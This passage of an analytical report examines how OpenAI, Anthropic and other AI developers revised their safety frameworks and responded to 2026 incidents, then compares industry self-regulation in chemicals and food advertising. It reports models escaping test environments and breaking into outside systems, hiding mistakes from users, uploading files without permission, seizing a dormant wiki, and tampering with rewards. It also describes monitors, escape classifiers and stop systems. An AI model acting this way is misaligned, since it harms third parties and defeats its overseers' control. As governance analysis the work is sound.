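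The delay matters because the 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The rule doesn't require OpenAI to publish that standard in the framework or let anyone outside the company judge it, so OpenAI could satisfy the wording by writing down safeguards as it went along. In August, some training of Astra was continuing under stricter security while much other work remained paused. Whether this amounted to a halt depends on when OpenAI considered the standard specified, which only OpenAI knows.

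A developer's practices can be stricter than its outdated framework, as OpenAI's appear to have been during those months. However, outsiders can't hold the company to practices that it has described in blog posts and may change in the next one.

### Anthropic and the pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its best-known promise, which was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy made this promise and defined the levels, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), along with the safeguards each would require.

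The pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the American government to regulate. Version 3.0 went much further, committing Anthropic to delay development over a serious risk of catastrophe only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

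Anthropic's reasons, as MarketNews summarises them, were that the thresholds had proved blurrier than it expected, regulation was moving slowly, and a company could hardly meet the requirements of the highest safety levels alone. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

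thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises on which many people had relied when they made important decisions. Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy revisable, and each version had come with an explanation. That is a fair defence against a charge of bad faith, but it also concedes the critics' main point. If the company can withdraw a pledge to stop before the pledge ever forces it to stop, nobody should have counted on it for protection.

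The argument about pace has some merit. Suppose three developers are within a month of one another and each would need four months to make its next model safe. If one stops, the public faces nearly the same danger a month later from the other two. But if all three adopt Anthropic's clause, none has to stop, because none has a significant lead, even though all three might prefer a general pause. A developer six months ahead could stop for four months and still be ahead. The duty to stop therefore applies when stopping would set a developer back least, and it lapses during a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to neglect safety.

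A smaller amendment had already shown that a company can adjust a standard just before having to meet it. In version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It first applied ASL-3 to a model later that month. The company may have learned that no developer could yet stop a skilled employee with legitimate access, but the timing is also consistent with trying to avoid a missed deadline.

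### Reports in place of limits

Version 3.0 also added Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, with provision for outside experts to review them. Another addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of public goals. Anthropic hopes the roadmap will be a "forcing function", meaning that public exposure will push its departments to cooperate on large projects.

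The reports could be a deeper reform than they sound. A threshold provides a yes or no test for one danger, whereas a report on overall risk can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when setting the thresholds. An outside reviewer who finds a weak argument in a report can give legislators and customers something specific to ask about. Still, Anthropic replaced a duty to stop under certain conditions with a duty to explain itself. It could publish a frank report of a serious danger, continue training because a competitor was close behind, and still comply fully with the policy.

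Early results from the roadmap are hard to judge. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved its goals of launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals were for activities rather than results, which leaves room for means–ends decoupling. To Anthropic's credit, it replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

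Version 3.2, published later in April, authorises the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, so managers can no longer pick a friendly reviewer without the Trust's agreement. It also entitles the trustees to regular briefings. None of these powers lets the trustees or the reviewers stop a model.

OpenAI made a similar but less complete exchange in 2025. It added two kinds of internal report, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, and promised to publish information about its tests and its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary. It also replaced its plan for regular safety drills with continuous attacks by testers on its safeguards. Unlike Anthropic, it kept its rules that high-risk models need sufficient safeguards before release and that development must halt at the Critical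 level until a standard exists.

Companies can still pause without having promised to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic maintained that its decision was unrelated to any security incident. The pauses weaken the claim that a company without a pledge will never stop. But the companies chose how long and how broad the pauses would be, so they are poor evidence of what either company would do if stopping meant losing its place in the market.

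### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI, like Anthropic, makes its promises conditional on what others do. Its 2025 framework lets it reduce the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

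The clause rests on an argument about marginal risk. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a second company whose model refuses to explain it prevents little harm and may lose customers. Fortune reported criticism from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI had anticipated the fear of a race to the bottom and responded by requiring itself to keep stronger safeguards than the other company.

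That requirement sets a low minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor released an equally capable model that blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective. Only its own judgment about overall risk would stop it from dropping that far. The public announcement is the better protection, because customers and legislators would at least know that standards were falling.

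Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some of its measures would benefit society much less if other developers did not adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. In its first framework, also from February 2025, Meta defined its threshold by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that adds nothing to what other tools already offer may never reach it.

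| Developer | What has to be true of others | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A competitor has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, but not to the competitor's level |
| Anthropic | A competitor is close behind or ahead | Continue development despite a serious risk |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers have not adopted similar measures | Decline to adopt some measures itself |
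| Meta | Other tools already make the same harm possible | Treat its model as below the threshold |

OpenAI's clause is the narrowest of the four because it requires an actual release by a careless competitor. Anthropic's duty can lapse even if its nearest competitor has behaved well.

Each clause is easier to defend alone than in combination with the others. When one developer relaxes a safeguard, it changes the conditions that the others look at, so one company's exception may lead to another's. Shared rules would avoid this. InfoCom reports that in December 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed common standards under which a developer would have to prove its safeguards adequate before a model passed an agreed level of capability, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. The proposal left open who would enforce the standards.

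### Meta and xAI

Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Zuckerberg's plan would have independent directors approve the release criteria, but it adds no new risks to that list.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised to update it within three months and took six. The August version includes a numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model: on a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts what it apparently believes, the model must be dishonest less than half the time. Critics objected that the benchmark measures lying under pressure and reveals little about whether people could still shut a model down. The limit is precise enough for anyone with the test to check, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

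### Who has to approve a change

At OpenAI, the people the framework binds also decide what goes into it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or his designee decides. The chief executive or his designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and OpenAI specifies that the group cannot block a decision by withholding its advice. The board may reverse a decision, but the framework does not require its approval in advance.

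Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the decision to drop the pause pledge presumably went through both. This procedure is stronger than OpenAI's, but it prevented neither the loss of the pledge nor frequent revision. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions. The first four revisions, up to version 3.0, took 29 months, and the next four took less than five months. The later versions kept the same main sections, so most of their changes were probably adjustments, but anyone who wants to know what Anthropic currently promises has to check often.

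OpenAI's legal framework has a stricter rule on publishing changes than its own framework. Managers must present material updates to a committee of directors and publish each change, with a justification, within 30 days. The deadline helps, but OpenAI still decides which updates are material and writes the justification. In the April 2025 change log, which had 12 entries, OpenAI introduced the clause on competitors as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk".

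## What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after the 2026 security incidents

A company can reform its practices without changing its safety framework. OpenAI had already set itself one programme of reforms before the 2026 incidents.

### OpenAI's 90-day review in 2024

In May 2024, the month it dissolved its superalignment team, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards. Bret Taylor, the chairman of the board, led the review, and the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman also sat on the committee. The other six of the nine members worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman and five senior staff, including the heads of security and alignment science.

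SD Times lists the five changes that OpenAI announced when the review ended:

- The committee would become an independent committee of the board, with power to delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.
- OpenAI would add staff for round-the-clock security and divide up access to information inside the company.
- It would explain more of its safety work in public.
- It would arrange more testing by outside organisations.
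- It would combine its safety frameworks into one, with clear criteria for launching a model.

Only the first of these changed who could decide. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, served alongside D'Angelo and Seligman. Altman no longer had a seat. This was formally a deep reform, but the committee's power to delay applied to releases. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the worst incident of 2026 was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

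OpenAI published the changes it had adopted but not the committee's findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee found other problems or made recommendations that the board rejected.

### How the companies explained the incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had entered real systems from a partner's test environment, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported a fourth from its own tests.

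Each company's explanation of its incidents shaped what it planned to change. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) quotes Kai Chen of OpenAI's alignment team, who blamed such incidents on weak security controls and on models that had improved faster than the company expected. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: "motivated reasoning", in which a model may have explained away signs that the systems around it were real, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

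These explanations point to stronger test environments, closer monitoring and better training. They are less likely to make a company ask whether its managers rushed. California's attorney general alleges roughly that in a lawsuit, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to asking this question when it acknowledged that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them.

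Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents, which would make the two companies' agendas sensible. But if the attorney general is right, better controls would leave the main cause in place.

### OpenAI's measures from August to November

OpenAI's first promise concerned outside testers, two of which had reported further incidents. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) committed to reviewing how it handles their riskier evaluations, including how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards and when a test has to stop. This measure came closest to addressing who approves a dangerous test. OpenAI gave no deadline beyond "the coming weeks".

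Three days later, OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed development of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Preparedness Framework already required this for a model that might have Critical hacking ability, so OpenAI was partly carrying out an existing commitment.

A larger set of measures followed on 18 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, developers reward a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. The company had also stopped models in its research clusters from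 running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later opened a more restricted route and assessed each workload before letting it resume.

Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI was also putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason, but gives no figure that anyone could check later.

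In the same announcement, OpenAI said it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitoring system flagging a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

#### Rules for disclosing incidents

On 16 September OpenAI published rules for reporting cases of misalignment. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters had revealed earlier that month that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised to write criteria for such cases.

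Under OpenAI's new rules, any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. The slowest track, for complex cases, has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The public may therefore wait longest to learn about the incidents that matter most to it, because cases that affect outsiders will generally go on that track.

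OpenAI released six reports with the rules. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the behaviour as observed in the previous six months, but CNA reports that the earliest case dated from October 2025, about 11 months before publication. In some cases, models hid mistakes from users or uploaded files to public websites without asking. OpenAI cautioned that the reports were not a complete list and did not show how often its models misbehave.

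An employee could now flag an incident like the wiki episode, and according to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI intends to favour disclosure even when it is unsure how significant a case is. If managers overruled the disclosure, the employee could appeal to senior leadership. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about publication. The chief executive or his designee appoints that group, so OpenAI could still decide not to disclose a similar episode.

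#### A second halt

On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the new monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

The wording of OpenAI's August rule suggests that it applied to this run. If it did, staff should have stopped the job well over an hour sooner. The alarm worked, but the response apparently fell short of the rule within five weeks of the announcement. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

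#### Safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. A test report might record that a model failed to escape in 1,000 attempts, but a safety case would have to explain why those attempts represent the real danger, what would happen if the model did escape, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. A reviewer could reject a safety case for a gap in its argument even if every test result were correct.

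OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. They include:

- avoiding rewards for models that cheat on a task
- tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with results that would block further training
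- keeping records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter
- pausing a run automatically after a serious alert

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how OpenAI's staff and customers use models. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced a process for safety cases. That suggests quick progress, though a company can introduce such a process well before its safety cases meet the standard used in aviation or nuclear power.

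#### Wider monitoring

In October, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and to its staff's use of its coding agent, Codex. According to Business Today, the first layer of monitoring looks for warning patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record and decide whether to involve a person.

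When OpenAI replayed the July incident through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to intervene, even if the response had been as slow as on 20 September. But OpenAI designed the system after studying the July incident, so the replay is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar failure than the September alert, which came in a case nobody had prepared for.

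#### Reviews at each stage

On 18 November OpenAI described a three-stage system in which researchers first train and test a model in isolation, then staff use it for practical work, and finally customers get access. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access because it cannot yet rely on alignment to prevent harm.

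The second stage, internal use, can be dangerous because the model can access the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests a model's alignment before this stage, partly by replaying records of real coding work to see how it behaves. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to build a stop function. The company also stops work automatically if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet. These measures directly address the delay of 20 September.

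### Anthropic's measures, before and after July

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. On 31 August it announced that both had resumed under new controls. It had built a classifier that automatically detects when a model tries to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, and it had isolated its riskiest cybersecurity tests more strongly. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some remained paused while staff reviewed them by hand.

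The company asked every partner that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt several practices. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and the partner verifies this before each evaluation. The partner also confirms that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for a way round it. Instructions to the model must state what it may and may not do. In the July incidents, Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access, which may have led it to question whether the systems it saw were real.

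These rules have a wider effect than repairing one partner's network would. They also mean that outside testers now work under conditions set by the company whose models they test.

Anthropic also looked for causes in training. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments whose flaws let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents, and Anthropic offers it only as a partial explanation.

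Some of the most demanding measures in the August announcement began before the incidents. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments and required staff to recertify the repaired ones before use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic says most teams had finished this work by early summer, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer of engineers as part of the response to the incidents.

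Anthropic took these steps before any public embarrassment, when few outsiders could have seen them, which weighs against the argument that companies reform only what outsiders will notice. But the programme overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners, and the July incidents arose there. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, and Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

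Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis of the incidents and planned an independent review by METR. It later delayed the training of new advanced models by six weeks.

### Areas reformed and areas not mentioned

The table sorts the measures announced since July 2026 by what they were meant to change. "Staff protection" means safeguards for employees who raise concerns, and "decision rights" means who may stop a training run, delay a release or settle a dispute.

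| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stronger isolation; training without internet access; promised review of partners' tests | Stronger isolation for risky tests; rules for testing partners |
| Monitoring | Emergency alert rule; monitoring of all frontier reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal Codex use | Classifier that blocks escape attempts; wider review of internal use |
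| Evidence of alignment | Safety cases; alignment tests before internal use; more computing power for studying models' reasoning; embedded assessors | Experiment on flawed training environments; stricter grounds for dismissing warnings; planned METR review |
| Disclosure | Standing rules, with deadlines for simpler cases | Promised findings on these incidents, but no standing rule |
| Staff protection | Empty, apart from the right to flag an incident and appeal | Empty |
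| Decision rights | Safety review between stages; emergency pauses and central stop system; Safety Advisory Group settles disclosure disputes | Empty |
| Pace of development | Two training pauses; engineering projects paused for security; GPT-6.1 Astra held back; proposed common limits | Paused evaluations and training environments; six-week delay; call for coordinated pacing |

OpenAI and Anthropic may have made changes that do not appear in their public documents. Both had internal channels for raising concerns before July and may have strengthened them without an announcement. Anthropic had also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers over outside reviews in April, which may explain why it announced no further change to decision rights. Its public agenda also gave it little reason to announce one, since decision rights are not among the four headings of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*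 (security, safeguards, alignment and policy).

Even so, the pattern complicates the critics' case. Both companies reformed containment and monitoring, which are expensive. Protecting employees from retaliation would cost little, but it would limit what managers can do. The rows with the fewest reforms are therefore those where managers would have to give up some control.

Every cell in the last row is filled, but the entries vary in substance. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, but doesn't say who would judge that. Its December proposal for common limits is more concrete. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity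 figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

### Temporary measures, new procedures and new powers

The pauses and some of the shifts in resources were temporary. Greg Brockman said that OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A pause can still have lasting effects if the company uses the time to build safeguards that remain, as OpenAI did in September when it added the extra layers of blocking.

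Other measures, including offline training, partner rules and continuous monitoring, are lasting changes to procedures and resources, provided the companies keep them. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. If a company monitored all its model activity this way, monitoring would take up about 17% of its computing capacity (20 of every 120 units), and managers short of capacity would be tempted to cut back on it.

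OpenAI also changed its rule for stopping a training run in an emergency. Staff on duty previously had to prove that something was wrong before they paused a run. Now they must pause it unless they can show that the alarm is false. This is a deeper change than extra monitoring, but it only covers a pause of hours or days and doesn't settle who may restart the run.

The power to approve a release seems to have changed least. Under the 2025 framework, as OpenAI described it, the company's leaders can reject the safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group recommends. The November system adds a required safety review before a model advances, but the group "may" review the result and does not have to. The required review can slow a hurried launch and leave a record for the directors, but it does not let the reviewers overrule the chief executive.

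Almost all of Anthropic's August measures concern procedures and resources. Its classifier can end a test automatically, which takes a small decision away from the person running it. None of the measures changed who may stop a whole training run or a release.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that reform affected a commercial decision is that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In November OpenAI named it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

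The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern what a model can do, whereas this fault concerned whether the model followed its instructions. OpenAI's stricter alignment requirements therefore probably contributed to the decision. A company that had reformed only its test networks could have isolated the model more securely during training and launched it on schedule.

OpenAI also had other reasons to wait. It had halted training a week earlier, and another incident would have been very damaging. An agent that exceeds its authority harms the customers who use it, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait, much as Meta did when it delayed Muse. OpenAI was still selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which reduced the loss from waiting.

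It is also unclear who made the decision, or whether the Safety and Security Committee used the power it gained in 2024 to delay releases. OpenAI can release the model once it decides the fault is fixed. If OpenAI published a limit on how often a model may exceed its authority, outsiders could judge whether the next version had met the standard or the company had lowered it.

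## How self-set reform worked in other industries

The latest reforms at OpenAI and Anthropic are only months old, so it is too early to tell whether they prevent harm. Chemical and food companies adopted their own reforms long enough ago that researchers have measured some of the results. Three cases are well documented: an American chemical safety programme, food companies' pledges on advertising to children, and a partnership between the British government and business to improve public health in England. In all three, companies had wide freedom to choose what to change, and outsiders did little checking.

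### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

The association's six codes contained more than 100 practices, covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, emergencies, transport and customers' use of chemicals. But the codes prescribed activities and left the results to each company. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called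 its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, using the toxic releases that federal law required factories to report. Their data covered 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, about a third of them owned by members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

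Members tended to be dirtier than similar firms, and they improved relative to their peers more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that looks at changes within each firm, they found no significant effect either way. That result depended entirely on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members' falling emissions could easily have judged Responsible Care a success. After 1990, however, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

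Their comparison did not show whether membership caused the slow progress or whether firms with stubborn pollution problems tended to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs the company less. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, even though nothing has changed there. Comparing such plants with similar non-member plants gives a better estimate of how membership affects pollution. The method would fail if the company used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

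Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all plants in the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of that decline. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants, and its main estimate was not significantly different from zero. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

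### The same programme and accidents

The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 per 100. Even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

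The larger figure is doubtful. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the data contained only 304 such accidents, and the estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. The model implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, whereas non-members actually had 1.12. It also gives a rate of 6.70 for accidents linked to process safety or to breaches of related safety rules, which is impossible because those accidents are a subset of the total. Still, both methods indicate that membership reduced accidents.

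The raw figures for both outcomes show the opposite. Members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year. In the earlier version of the pollution study, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for non-members. Both conclusions therefore depend heavily on how well the researchers corrected for differences between members and non-members.

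Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by what each improvement cost and who gained from it. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and workers want safe plants. Managers can achieve much of the improvement by paying closer attention. Responsible Care encouraged this by making chief executives sign annual reports and discuss their records with each other at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, however, often required new equipment or a redesigned production process, and some of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company might earn nothing by releasing less.

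The programme covered both pollution and accidents, and the association enforced it equally loosely for both. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, a firm probably profited from carrying out a plan to prevent accidents, but often didn't from carrying out one to cut pollution.

After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a national commission recommended that oil and gas drillers adopt a scheme modelled on Responsible Care. At the time, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, nobody had tested whether Responsible Care reduced accidents. Their later findings give some support for using such a scheme to reduce accidents, but none for using it to reduce routine pollution.

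### Advertising food to children

Food companies made their pledges under explicit threat of government action. In 2005 the EU's health commissioner told them to stop advertising directly to children or face legislation. In the United States, the Institute of Medicine recommended that Congress intervene if voluntary reform failed. *An analysis of the content of food industry pledges* (Hawkes and Harris, 2011) found 13 pledges worldwide by the end of 2009, involving 52 companies. Trade bodies ran most of the pledges and set minimum terms, which companies could exceed in their own published commitments.

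Three definitions determined what the pledges covered.

Twelve of the 13 marketing pledges applied only to children under 12. Coca-Cola's commitments looked unusually broad because they covered almost all its drinks, but they affected little of the marketing to young people, since American soft drink companies directed 96% of that spending at teenagers.

Ten pledges treated media as **directed at children** only if children made up at least half the audience. Such a pledge would cover a cartoon watched by 100,000 people, 60,000 of them children. It would not cover a family talent show watched by a million people, 300,000 of them children, although five times as many children would see the advertisements. Some companies set a stricter threshold, such as Mars at 25%. Quebec's law covers some advertising even when children make up less than 15% of the audience.

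Most pledges on advertising food to children let companies exempt healthier foods and decide which foods qualified. Hawkes and Harris counted 29 different sets of nutritional criteria. A common limit was 12 grams of added sugar per serving, but companies also chose the serving size. A cereal that is 40% sugar contains 12 grams in a 30-gram serving and 20 grams in a 50-gram serving, so the company could advertise it to children by choosing the smaller serving. A later review, *Food Advertisement and Marketing Policies Aimed at Reducing Childhood Obesity*, identifies the same loophole in the American and Canadian schemes.

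The pledges also left out packaging, the companies' own cartoon characters and almost all promotion inside shops. Hawkes and Harris cite a study that found American companies increased youth-oriented promotions on packaging while their pledge was coming into force.

A food company could fully keep a pledge to limit advertising to children and still reach many of them with advertisements for unhealthy food. In 2020 an industry body reported 100% adherence to its pledge on television, in print and online in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But *Marketing of Food and Beverages to Children in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* points out that the pledge covered only children's programmes and left out shops and the sponsorship of children's activities.

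### What children saw

Most measurements of children's exposure to food advertising come from the United States, where large companies launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative in 2006. Early results were poor. In 2009, products high in fat, sugar or sodium still accounted for 86% of the food advertisements children saw, according to research cited by Harris (2015). That figure includes advertisements from companies outside the initiative.

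Another study compared advertisements aimed at children in 2007, before the initiative took effect, with a similar sample from 2013. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that most of the products that participating companies advertised to children still fell into the poorest nutritional category. Many companies had classed products as healthy after slightly reducing their sugar, fat or salt.

The companies later tightened their rules. *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* examined what followed, using audience ratings from five years between 2013 and 2022. According to New Food's *US children now see fewer unhealthy food and drink ads*, children saw over 95% fewer food advertisements during children's programmes, although 60% of the remaining ones were for unhealthy products. Children under 12 still saw more than 1,000 food advertisements a year on average,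 and up to 90% of that exposure came from programmes with a smaller share of children in the audience.

The 95% fall within the area the companies had agreed to cover is evidence that self-set promises can change behaviour. However, the study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have happened because children watched fewer of these programmes. Most of the remaining exposure came from programmes outside the pledge.

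Researchers had identified this gap years earlier. Medical Xpress (2013) reported their calculation that the initiative would cover about 70% of the food advertising children saw if it included programmes whose audiences were at least 20% children or had at least 500,000 child viewers. The companies nevertheless kept a threshold based on audience share, which FoodIngredientsFirst gives as 35%.

Outside pressure did sometimes widen the pledges. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission called on the American initiative to cover video games, mobile phones, companies' own websites and word-of-mouth marketing, and the initiative added them the following year. It also abolished an option that had let companies apply the nutritional limits to only half of their advertising. Most participants had never chosen that option or had already stopped using it, so abolishing it affected only a minority of them.

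### England's Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies and other organisations chose from a list of voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. By April 2015, 781 organisations had signed up. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, examined six of the food pledges, for which 95% of the signatories came from the food industry.

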